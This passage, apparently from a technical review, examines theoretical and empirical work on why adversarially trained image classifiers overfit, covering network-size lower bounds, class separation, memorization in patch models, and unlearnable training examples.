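Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law and robust generalization as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* claims to solve. The paper assumes squared loss, labels between $-1$ and $1$, and a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ that fits the clean training data to an error of at most $\sigma^2 - \tau$. An attack moves each prediction by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, so the robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \tau} + \Lambda\varepsilon)^2$. On new data no function can have an expected error below the noise level $\sigma^2$. Hence

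$$\text{gap in robust squared error} \ge \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \tau} + \Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

The paper combines this with an upper bound on the gap. The highest and lowest values of $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ are themselves functions of $x$ with Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. The attack therefore at most doubles the standard measure of the loss's complexity, which is its ability to fit random signs. That complexity shrinks like $\Lambda n^{-1/d}$ in high dimensions. If $\Lambda\varepsilon$ is small, the two bounds are compatible only when $\Lambda$ is at least of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as without an attack.

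This is a real link between smoothness and the gap, but a weak explanation of robust overfitting. The gap it establishes comes from fitting noisy labels, which also happens in standard training. The lower bound also shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows, whereas the measured gap in deep networks increases. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the bound is 0.2 without an attack, 0.145 when $\Lambda\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.07 when $\Lambda\varepsilon = 0.2$. Since $P$ does not appear in the bound, it cannot be used to predict whether a larger network would help.

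The experiments compare the two scaling laws on MNIST, using ten training-set sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 images and ten convolutional networks with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Each network trained on clean images until its test loss had not improved for ten epochs. The steepest slope between any two training images, with the outputs squeezed into the range from $-1$ to $1$, gave a lower estimate of $\Lambda$. This estimate grew roughly like $n^{0.16}P^{0.03}$. The exponents are $0.5$ and $-0.5$ in Bubeck and Sellke's formula, and $0.1$ and $0$ in Wu and colleagues' formula if MNIST has an effective dimension of 10. The paper concludes that Wu and colleagues' formula fits better.

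The way the slope was measured could produce this result by itself. Once a network's outputs are close to $-1$ or $1$ on all training images, the steepest slope is about 2 divided by the distance between the closest pair with different outputs. That distance shrinks slowly as the data set grows and hardly depends on the network, so the estimate would rise slowly with $n$ and barely change with $P$. Both formulas are also only lower bounds, so a network's $\Lambda$ may exceed them by any amount. The experiments did not use adversarial training or measure robust error, so they do not test the claimed connection to robust generalization.

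## How large must a network be to classify new data robustly?

A network fits its training set robustly if it classifies every point correctly within a finite number of balls, one around each training example. Kim and colleagues found that this requires no extra parameters when the radius is very small, but many more when it is larger. To be robust on new data, the network must be correct around every input the data distribution can produce. Li and colleagues proved that this can require a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension $d$, even when a linear rule classifies the clean data perfectly.

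Suppose any two possible inputs with different labels are at least $2s$ apart, and let the perturbation radius be $\varepsilon = cs$ with $c$ below 1, so that a perfectly robust classifier exists. The theorem holds in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. For small $s$ and any such $c$, there are two linearly separable classes at this distance for which every ReLU network with fewer than about

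$$(2s)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust error of at least $C\mu$. Here $C$ is a fixed constant, and $\mu$ measures how evenly the distribution covers the possible inputs, with $\mu = 1$ for a uniform distribution. Without this factor the theorem would fail, because nearly all new examples could come from a few easy points.

### A grid with arbitrary labels

The proof is easiest to follow in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Let $K$ be $1/(2s)$ rounded down, and let each of the first $d-1$ coordinates take one of the values $1/K, 2/K, \dots, 1$. This gives a grid of $G = K^{d-1}$ points. Give each grid point $i$ an arbitrary label $\phi(i)$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and set the last coordinate to

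$$x^{(d)} = \tfrac12 + \nu\,\phi(i), \qquad 0 < \nu \le \varepsilon.$$

Positive examples therefore lie slightly above the plane $x^{(d)} = 1/2$ and negative ones slightly below it, so a linear rule that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors on clean data. Li and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can learn a linear rule with clean error $\beta$ from about $d/\beta^2$ examples.

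An attacker can defeat this rule by moving the last coordinate by $\nu$, which puts every input on the plane. The other coordinates still determine the label, because neighbouring grid points are at least $2s$ apart and the attacker cannot move an input halfway to its neighbour. A robust classifier can round these coordinates to the nearest grid point and look up its label in a table. But the labels follow no pattern, so the table needs an entry for every point. For $s = 0.1$ and $d = 11$, the grid has $5^{10}$ points, or about 9.8 million.

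Nakkiran (2019) had used a similar construction in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. The input is a string of random bits $z$ plus one extra coordinate, $\varepsilon g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the label. A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy by reading the extra coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute $g$ from the bits. If $g$ is hard enough to compute, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time has a robust error close to 50%.

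Nakkiran measures complexity by running time, whereas Li and colleagues count parameters. Li and colleagues also say that earlier hardness results ignored the separation between classes, but this doesn't seem to apply to Nakkiran's result, because inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit and so are at least 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$. Nakkiran acknowledges that a function this hard is unlikely to appear in nature.

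### Counting the labellings

The proof compares the size of the grid with the networks' VC dimension, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can produce every labelling of the corners of a triangle but not of any four points.

Suppose that for every choice of $\phi$, some network with at most $P$ parameters had zero robust error. The attacker can move each input onto the plane, so the network would have to give each projected grid point its label $\phi(i)$. Since $\phi$ is arbitrary, the family of networks could label the $G$ projected points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least $G$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with $P$, so $P$ would have to be exponential in $d$.

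Li and colleagues extend this to networks that make some errors. Suppose that for every $\phi$, some network is robust on at least 90% of the grid. Let $V = G/2$, and count the sets of $V$ points that the networks label correctly. Sets with the same points but different labels count as different sets.

Each $\phi$ contributes at least $\binom{0.9G}{V}$ such sets, and there are $2^G$ choices of $\phi$. A given labelled set can occur for at most $2^{G-V}$ of them, because it determines $V$ labels and leaves the other $G-V$ free. The networks therefore produce at least $2^V\binom{0.9G}{V}$ different labelled sets. There are only $\binom{G}{V}$ ways to choose the points, so for at least one choice the number of labellings is at least

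$$\frac{2^V\binom{0.9G}{V}}{\binom{G}{V}} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{2(0.9G - V)}{G - V}\right)^{V} = 1.6^V.$$

By a standard result, a family with VC dimension $v \le V$ can label $V$ points in at most $(eV/v)^v$ ways. For $v = V/10$ this is about $1.39^V$, which is too few, so the VC dimension must exceed $V/10 = G/20$.

To convert this into a parameter count, Li and colleagues embed every network of size $P$ in one larger network with about $P^3$ parameters. The larger network's VC dimension is at most of order $P^6$, so $P$ must be at least about $(G/20)^{1/6}$. In the 11-dimensional example, this is only about 9 parameters, fewer than the input's 11 coordinates. The bound is weak in large part because of the embedding. Applying the $P^2$ limit on VC dimension directly to the original family, as Li and colleagues do in other proofs, would give about 700 parameters.

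The bound still grows exponentially. With the same $s$ and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it exceeds $10^{350}$ parameters. The proof also works for any model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters, including networks with sigmoid activations.

The bound does not depend on $c$, which matches experiments poorly. For a fixed grid data set, the linear rule is perfectly robust while $\varepsilon$ is below $\nu$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\nu$, the full exponential bound applies and does not increase further. But in experiments with deep networks, the robust generalization gap grows gradually with the radius.

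### How many parameters are enough

Exponentially many parameters are also sufficient for any two classes at least $2s$ apart. Let $A$ be the positive class and $B$ the negative one, and let

$$f^*(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, B) - \mathrm{dist}(x, A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x, A) + \mathrm{dist}(x, B)}.$$

This function is $1$ on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$. An attacker who moves a positive input by at most $cs$ leaves it within $cs$ of $A$ and at least $2s - cs$ from $B$, so $f^*$ is at least $1 - c$ there. Any network that differs from $f^*$ by less than $1 - c$ therefore has the correct sign on every perturbed input.

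Since $f^*$ changes by at most $1/s$ per unit of distance, a network can approximate it this closely by dividing the unit cube into cells of width about $(1-c)s$. Ignoring constants, this takes roughly $((1-c)s)^{-d}$ parameters, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$ for $s = 0.1$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 11$.

A network needs far fewer parameters for the grid data. Only 9.8 million different inputs can occur, so a network that robustly memorizes all of them is also robust on new data. The constructions for robust memorization use about $Gd$, or 107 million, parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

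Even when classes are well separated, classifying clean data can require a large network. A full $d$-dimensional grid with spacing $2s$ is well separated under any labelling, and Li and colleagues show that some of these labellings require about $(2s)^{-d/2}$ parameters even without an attack. They therefore needed linear separability to show that robust classification can require many more parameters than clean classification.

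### Does separation make robustness attainable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had used a similar distance function to reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images with different labels and found that it was well above $2\varepsilon$ at the usual radii. The exceptions were a few duplicates and badly labelled images in SVHN and in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes. Because a perfectly robust classifier exists when classes are separated in this way, they argued that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

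They also repeated the measurement with random labels:

| Data set | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Yang and colleagues used the last column to show that real classes are farther apart than random ones. In the same column, CIFAR-10 images with random labels are still separated by about four times the usual radius, yet no classifier could predict random labels on new images. Separation in a sample therefore shows that a robust fit to the sample exists, but not that anyone can learn a rule that works on new data.

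Yang and colleagues also trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet with access to the CIFAR-10 test set, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images. This proves that a network of ordinary size can be robust on those 10,000 images, but not that it can be robust on the whole distribution, because the network could have memorized the test set.

Li and colleagues respond to the argument from separation by noting that a robust function may exist but be too complicated for a network of moderate size. The objection is fair, and the two results are compatible. Neither shows how large a network must be to classify photographs robustly.

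### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs do not fill the whole space of possible pixel values. Many researchers assume that they lie near a manifold, a curved surface with a much smaller dimension $k$. Li and colleagues cite a study that reduced the 784 pixel values of MNIST digits to about ten numbers. For data on a suitably regular manifold, they prove that about

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{(1-c)s}\right)^{\tilde k}, \qquad \tilde k \text{ of order } k\log d,$$

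parameters are enough for zero robust error in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The proof again approximates $f^*$, but first it projects small patches of the manifold onto about $\tilde k$ dimensions.

This bound is much smaller than the general one but still far too large to be useful. For MNIST, with $k = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a class distance of 0.737, the bound falls from about $10^{448}$ parameters to about $10^{134}$, ignoring constants. Yet Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer network that classified 98.0% of MNIST test images correctly under attack at radius 0.1.

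The manifold bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the manifold, but an attacker can change the pixels in any direction. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the data lie on a flat, low-dimensional surface, perturbations pointing away from that surface can fool trained two-layer networks. A network that satisfies Li and colleagues' definition could therefore still be easy to attack in practice.

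They also give a lower bound of about

$$\left(2s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

parameters, so the cost remains exponential in $k$ when $2s\sqrt{d/k}$ is a constant below 1. If that quantity is 1 or more, the bound tells us nothing. With CIFAR-10's class distance of 0.212, $k$ would have to be greater than about 138. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, estimated a dimension of about 28 from how the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the data set grows. At that value the lower bound is empty.

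Its proof places widely spaced points on the manifold and counts the labels that networks give to the unperturbed points. The same argument applies to clean classification, so the result does not show that robust classification requires a larger network than clean classification.

### Do photographs resemble the grid?

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10, like the grid, has both large features that are hard to learn from and tiny features that predict the label but are easy to erase. They used principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Components 513 to 3,072 contain 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% clean test accuracy.

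For robustness, they trained networks whose scores change by at most the size of the input perturbation. This lets them certify that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. The next table gives the networks' test accuracy and their certified robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon = 36/255$.

| Components kept | Share of variation (%) | Clean accuracy, ordinary network (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
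|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

With the middle components removed, CIFAR-10 behaves somewhat like the grid. Adding the small components raises clean accuracy from 43% to 86% but robust accuracy by only 4 points. The full data set resembles the grid much less. Its first 512 components give almost the same robust accuracy as the whole image, so its larger features, unlike the grid's, contain a pattern that networks can learn. On the grid, a learner without the last coordinate can only memorize.

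The grid is also hard to learn because a training set of 50,000 examples includes at most 0.5% of its 9.8 million points. If the labels are random, the training set gives no information about the labels of the other points, so robust error is close to 50% however large the network is. Prach and Lampert prove this for a grid with two values per coordinate. With 50,000 examples and 23 dimensions, every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, although a linear rule has perfect clean accuracy. Even when a network with a few hundred million parameters is feasible, it is usually impractical to collect a training set that covers nearly every possible input.

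Yu and colleagues (2025) construct tasks that a two-layer ReLU network of width $W_0$ can classify perfectly. With fewer than about $dW_0$ training examples, however, some networks that minimize the training loss are inaccurate on new data. This result concerns clean accuracy, but it supports the idea that a task requiring a large network may also require a large training set.

In Prach and Lampert's experiments, the amount of training data affected robust accuracy more than network size did. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points with the same network and total computation. If network size were the main limit, more data should have helped little. The gains faded as they added more generated images, up to a million, without enlarging the network, so size may become the limit with much larger training sets.

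Prach and Lampert's networks could also fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, and one did so almost perfectly even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck. They acknowledge that the fit alone does not prove this, because the whole distribution might require a larger network than the training set does. The effect of adding data at a fixed network size is better evidence.

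Li and colleagues say their proof formalizes the common belief that robustness requires a more complicated decision boundary. A network can also lack such a boundary because training did not produce one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a two-class example in which trained ReLU networks had simpler boundaries than robustness required, while a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training point was much more robust. The paper adds that a complicated boundary does not necessarily imply a high VC dimension.

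### From the best network to the trained one

The exponential bound applies even to the best network of a given size, however it is found. Yu and colleagues instead analyse the networks that training is meant to find. They consider two-layer networks with parameters between $-1$ and $1$ that minimize the ordinary loss on clean training data.

The theorem compares two margins, where the margin on an example is the network's output multiplied by the true label. Suppose some network of width $W_0$ has a margin of at least $m_0$ on every clean training example. Suppose also that no network of this width has an average margin above $m_1$ once we add one suitably perturbed copy of each example to the data. If $m_1$ is far below $m_0$, robust memorization is much harder than ordinary memorization.

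A wider network can combine many copies of the narrow one. Minimizing the clean loss at width $W$ therefore gives an average clean margin of at least about $m_0W/W_0$. The average over clean and perturbed examples together is at most about $m_1W/W_0$. The average on the perturbed examples alone must then be below about

$$-(m_0 - 2m_1)\frac{W}{W_0}.$$

If $m_0 > 2m_1$, this is negative, so the network must misclassify some perturbed examples. The network's output is at most of order $dW$, so the share it misclassifies is at least of order $(m_0 - 2m_1)/(dW_0)$. Extending the result to new data weakens the bound by a term of order $\sqrt{\log(d)/n}$.

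For CIFAR-10, the extra term is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore informative only if the difference in margins is at least about 1% of the largest output a network of width $W_0$ could produce. It also does not cover adversarial training, because the negative margins on perturbed examples would affect that training.

Neither result can explain robust overfitting. In the best-known run of Rice and colleagues, the network lost robustness after its best epoch while its size stayed the same, so limited size cannot account for the loss. Limited size could explain at most part of the error at the best epoch.

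Even that remaining error can be reduced without changing the architecture. Yang and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Without adding parameters, this raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and shrank the robust generalization gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points. With plain adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap from 49.9 to 44.1 points, but robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

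## How does a network come to be robust on its training data only?

The results on network size do not show which solution training will find. Li and Li construct a classifier of moderate size that is accurate on clean data and robust on its training data, but not robust on new data. They then prove that a simplified form of adversarial training produces a network with these properties.

### The composite classifier

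Start with an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that makes almost no errors on clean data but that small perturbations often fool. Then overwrite its output near every training input:

$$f_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training input } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Li and Li assume that the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so balls with different labels never overlap. The composite is therefore perfectly robust on its training data. Overwriting also adds no clean errors, because any new input inside the ball around $x_i$ has label $y_i$.

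On new data, the composite is about as fragile as $f_{\text{clean}}$, provided the attacker can usually find a harmful point outside the training balls. Li and Li's assumptions do not quite guarantee this condition. For example, if only 1,000 different inputs were possible, a large training set would contain them all, and the composite would be robust everywhere. The condition seems reasonable for high-dimensional data that are spread out.

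Li and Li build the composite as a ReLU network by adding one correction per training example to $f_{\text{clean}}$. Each correction works like a bump in the network of Li and colleagues, except that a small extra subnetwork scales it by $y_i - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, and the corrections are added to a good clean classifier instead of a constant.

All $n$ corrections together cost about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If a clean classifier needs a number of parameters that grows only as a power of $d$, written $\mathrm{poly}(d)$, the sizes are ordered as follows:

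$$\underbrace{\mathrm{poly}(d)}_{\text{clean}} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\mathrm{poly}(d) + nd}_{\text{composite}} \;\ll\; \underbrace{\exp(d)}_{\text{robust, worst case}}$$

The last size comes from extending the exponential bound of Li and colleagues to classes that a linear rule cannot separate. Li and Li suggest that adversarial training may tend towards the composite because of this ordering of sizes. Their explanation requires training to favour solutions that need few parameters, and the ordering does not establish that it does.

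The ordering also holds only for large $d$. On the 11-dimensional grid from the previous section, a composite for 50,000 examples needs roughly 550,000 parameters, far more than even the sharper lower bound of about 700 for a robust classifier.

### Do trained networks resemble the composite?

Li and Li tested whether the loss of adversarially trained networks is flat around their training images. They measured how steep the loss became, and how much it rose, within various distances of an image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss was flat up to the training radius and steep beyond it.

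A fully robust network could also become steep beyond $\varepsilon$, because training doesn't penalize steepness there. Comparing training and test images is more informative. As training went on, the loss within the training radius became flatter around CIFAR-10 training images and steeper around test images. This fits the composite, although the network trained for only 15 epochs.

Li and Li also bound the robust loss on new data by the robust training loss plus a term proportional to

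$$n^{-1/(d+2)} \times \text{average steepness around new inputs}.$$

The bound links the gap to steepness, but it barely depends on the amount of data. For CIFAR-10, the first factor is 0.996, and doubling the training set would lower it by about 0.02%.

To test how much capacity robust memorization takes in practice, they trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% with a widening factor of 1 to 79.82% with 2, 97.37% with 5 and 99.57% with 10. The widest network has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the narrowest.

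The robust generalization gap stayed large while training accuracy rose, then narrowed gradually in the largest networks. For comparison, Rice and colleagues' 28-layer network of the same width ended with 48.6% robust test accuracy.

One experiment on MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, used a very small convolutional network and progressively larger versions of it. Robust training accuracy was 11.70% for networks up to eight times the original size, because they gave every image the same label. It rose to 99.3% at twelve times the original size. With standard training, the networks that had failed in this way could still learn to classify unperturbed images accurately.

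In these experiments, robust fitting needs more capacity than clean fitting, as the ordering suggests. But the MNIST failures may come partly from optimization. Even a tiny network should be able to tell some digits apart robustly, so limited capacity alone probably doesn't explain why its output did not depend on its input. The experiments also don't test the exponential bound. The narrowing gap suggests that the extra parameters in wide networks help with more than memorization.

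### A model with one signal and many noise patches

To study training, Li and Li use artificial inputs made of $k$ patches with $p$ numbers each, so each input has $d = kp$ numbers. One patch contains the signal $a\,y\,v$, where $a$ is the signal strength, $y$ is the label, $1$ or $-1$, and $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no component along $v$. In a photograph, the signal might be a cat's whiskers and the noise an uninformative background.

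The network applies $m$ filters $w_1, \dots, w_m$ to every patch and adds up the cubes of their responses. Up to a constant factor, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle w_r, x[j]\rangle^3.$$

This is a two-layer convolutional network whose second-layer weights are constant. Its margin on training example $i$ splits into two parts:

$$y_i f(x_i) = a^3 U + V_i, \qquad U = \sum_r \langle w_r, v\rangle^3.$$

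$U$ measures how well the network has learned the signal. $V_i$ is the contribution of the example's own noise patches.

During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $v$. The worst attack shrinks the signal from $a$ to $a - \varepsilon$ and leaves the noise alone, so the attacked margin is $(a-\varepsilon)^3U + V_i$. Li and Li set $\varepsilon$ just below $a$, with

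$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{a} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The attack therefore removes nearly all of the signal, but an example's noise still identifies it.

### The three phases

If $\varepsilon = 0.9a$, an attack leaves a tenth of the signal. Because the network cubes its responses, the attacked signal then contributes a thousandth as much to the margin as the clean signal.

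In the first phase, the network learns the signal from clean examples. If a filter's response to $v$ is $u$, each step of size $\alpha$ increases $u$ by an amount of order $\alpha a^3u^2$. The filter that starts with the largest positive response therefore grows fastest. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$, its response reaches order $1/a$ after about

$$T_0 \approx \frac{1}{\alpha a^3 \sigma_0}$$

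steps, when the clean margin is of order one. In the example, let that margin be 3.

The signal then almost stops growing. Each example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{\text{margin}})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05 on clean examples. Attacked examples have a margin of only 0.003, so their loss is still almost as high as at the start. But their gradient along $v$ contains the factor $(a-\varepsilon)^3$, so they strengthen the signal a thousand times more slowly than clean examples did at first.

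In the last phase, the network reduces the remaining loss by memorizing noise. The attack does not weaken the noise patches, so their gradients keep their full strength. High-dimensional noise patches are also nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can fit one example's noise without much effect on the others. $V_i$ reaches order one after about

$$T_1 \approx \frac{n}{\alpha\sigma_0\sigma^3p^{3/2}}$$

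steps. The ratio $T_1/T_0$ is $n\,(a/\sigma\sqrt p)^3$, where $\sigma\sqrt p$ is the typical length of a noise patch. Noise takes longer to learn because each noise pattern occurs in only one of the $n$ examples and is weaker than the signal.

If $V_i$ also reaches 3, and the noise in a new input contributes 0.1 in a random direction, the margins are as follows:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Margin |
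|---|---|---|---|
| Training, clean | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training, attacked | 0.003 | 3 | 3.003 |
| New, clean | 3 | ±0.1 | 2.9 or 3.1 |
| New, attacked | 0.003 | ±0.1 | −0.097 or 0.103 |

An attacked new example has a negative margin about half the time. Li and Li prove that after a number of steps polynomial in $p$, $U$ is of order $a^{-3}$ and every $V_i$ is of order one, with high probability. They also prove that as $p$ grows, clean test error and robust training error tend to zero, while robust test error has a lower bound that tends to one half.

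The theorem does not cover plain adversarial training, which is the case $\lambda = 1$. Li and Li minimize a mixture with weight $1-\lambda$ on the clean loss and $\lambda$ on the adversarial loss, and they require $\lambda < 1$. In the model, the network learns the signal through the clean loss. With $\lambda = 1$, it would have to learn the signal from attacked examples alone, so it might memorize the noise first and fail on clean data too. Deep networks trained only on perturbed images still classify most clean test images correctly, so their clean accuracy must come from something other than the clean loss.

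### The synthetic experiment

Li and Li simulated the model with 20 training examples, two patches of 100 numbers, ten filters and $\lambda = 0.9$. After 100 steps, the network's clean accuracy was 100% on the training data and 98.5% on test data, and its robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on test data. The signal rose before the noise, as the theory predicts. According to the formulas, the noise takes 20 times as long to rise as the signal, but the clean loss has a weight of only 0.1, which slows the signal about tenfold and reduces the gap to a factor of about two.

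The low robust test accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signal strength and the radius were both 10, so an attacker could erase the signal completely. A positive and a negative example with the same noise then become identical, so no classifier can have an expected robust accuracy above 50% on new data. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be slightly smaller than $a$, which avoids this problem, at least for attacks on the signal patch.

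### Robustness to a narrow attack

Li and Li restrict the training attack to the signal direction to simplify the analysis, but the conclusion depends on this restriction. In the theorem, the signal is much stronger than the noise when $p$ is large. Suppose the noise patches of a training example have a combined length of $0.1a$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $0.9a$ who may change every patch can reverse all the noise with a perturbation of length $0.2a$ and still remove about 88% of the signal. In the worked example, this attack lowers the margin from 6 to about $-3$.

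The trained network is therefore not robust on its training data under the usual definition, which allows any perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. But deep networks resist PGD attacks on their training images even though PGD can change every pixel. The composite classifier is also robust in this way, so the theorem does not show that training finds the composite.

An unrestricted attack also makes robustness on new data impossible in this model if the signal is equally likely to be in any patch. A positive example with the signal in one patch and a negative example with it in another are about $1.4a$ apart, which is less than $2\varepsilon = 1.8a$. Some point is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so no classifier can be robust on both. Pairing up all inputs in this way shows that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. Under the narrow attack, a perfectly robust rule exists because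 even a weakened signal points in the right direction. The theorem is informative only for the narrow attack, where training fails to learn this available rule strongly enough.

The constant second-layer weights matter less. With a cubic activation, multiplying a second-layer weight by 8 has the same effect as doubling the filter, so keeping these weights constant does not limit what the network can represent. It could still change how fast different filters grow. Li and Li also make the positive and negative filters exact opposites, so reversing the sign of an input reverses the output. This suits their symmetric data, but photographs don't have this symmetry.

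### A smaller radius

An $\varepsilon$ close to $a$ is hard to reconcile with image data. Twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius is only about 29% of the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between training images of different classes. In the patch model, an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3a$ would leave 70% of the signal, and that remainder would contribute 34% as much to the margin as the full signal. Training on attacked examples would then keep strengthening the network's response to the signal until it classified them correctly, and the network would have much less need to memorize noise.

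In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, the same two researchers, Li and Li (2024), reached a more favourable result with a small radius. They studied inputs with strong features in a few patches and weak features in many, and set the radius to about the length of a noise patch, far below the strength of the strong features. They proved that standard training mainly learns the weak features, which an attacker can replace with those of another class. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong ones, so the network becomes more robust. They justify the small radius with Yang and colleagues' measurements, and the same argument counts against the large radius in the later paper.

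Memorizing the training data does not always harm robust generalization. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2024) proves that two-layer networks can reach both almost zero robust training loss and nearly optimal robust test error under moderate $\ell_2$ perturbations.

### Examples the network cannot learn

Lee and Chung showed that harmful memorization can occur even when the attack radius is not close to the signal strength. They use a similar patch model, in which the training attack again changes only the signal patch. But a few training examples carry a different signal, which the network cannot represent because its filters must stay orthogonal to it. The test data contain only the learnable signal.

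In Lee and Chung's analysis, if all training examples are learnable, the network learns the signal, its noise responses stay as small as they were at the start, and robust test error tends to zero. Li and Li found the opposite for data in which every example has a learnable signal. The attack radius is the most likely reason for the difference, since Lee and Chung assume the attack does not erase the signal. In their simulations, the signal strength was 5 and the radius was 0.5.

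When the training data contains a few unlearnable examples, robust test error ends at one half or more. The network can reduce the loss on these examples only by memorizing their noise. An attacker can exploit a filter that responds strongly to this noise, because adding a little of it to a new input can outweigh the correctly learned signal.

Lee and Chung looked for such examples in CIFAR-10 by training 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods and testing each at its most robust epoch. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of these images and trained a new network on the whole training set. The network fitted almost all of the shuffled labels under attack, and its robust test accuracy changed during training in nearly the same way as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of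 learnable images severely lowered robust test accuracy. So the network seems to learn little that generalizes from the hard images, even when their labels are correct.

The number of unlearnable images also grew with the radius, from 38 at $2/255$ to 7,865 at $10/255$. This could help explain why the gap and the fall tend to grow with $\varepsilon$.

The evidence on network size is mixed. Only 1,697 images were unlearnable for a 28-layer Wide ResNet, so it should overfit less than a ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues found that robustness fell slightly less when they doubled the width of a Wide ResNet, but Wei and colleagues' smaller PreActResNet-18 lost less robustness than either Wide ResNet. This comparison is rough because the training details differed between the two papers.

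### A poor end state or a fall?

Li and Li prove a result about the network at the end of training. They do not prove that its robust test accuracy was ever higher, and their proof suggests that it was not. The proof shows that every filter's response to the signal stays at or below order $1/a$ throughout training, so the attacked signal contributes almost nothing at any step. In the synthetic experiment, the 50% ceiling on expected robust test accuracy also applies at every step.

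The model produces a widening gap, because robust training error falls to zero while robust test error stays near one half or above. It also explains how clean accuracy can remain high. But it does not explain why robust test accuracy peaks and then declines. It also does not explain why more data helps, because the theorem gives the same lower bound on robust test error for any $n$ that grows as a power of $p$, as long as the number of filters grows with $n$.

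Lee and Chung's analysis comes closer to showing robust test accuracy fall during training. They assume that the signal strength is at least about $\sigma\sqrt p/n^{1/3}$, which makes $T_1$ at least as large as $T_0$. If $T_1$ is much larger, there is a period when the network has learned the signal but its noise responses are still small. Robust test error should be low during this period, by the same reasoning as when all examples are learnable. It should then rise once the network memorizes the noise of the unlearnable examples. Their theorem compares only final errors, but this sequence matches the observed order.

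Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, treat adversarial training by SGD with momentum as a dynamical system. They track the mean and spread of a probability distribution over the network's parameters to bound the robust generalization error at each step. Such a bound can reflect the timing of learning-rate changes more closely than a theorem about the final network, but it is only an upper bound.

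## Why does a linear model lose robustness by fitting noiseless data perfectly?

In the patch models, a network loses robustness because it memorizes noise in its training inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied a simpler case in which the model and the true rule are both linear and every label is correct. Even then, the perfect fit that gradient descent approaches is less robust than a solution that stops short of fitting the data perfectly.

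### Regression with exact answers

Each input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the response is $y = \langle\theta^\star, x\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta^\star$ of length 1. When $d > n$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the $n$ training examples exactly. Ridge regression picks one solution by penalizing long weight vectors:

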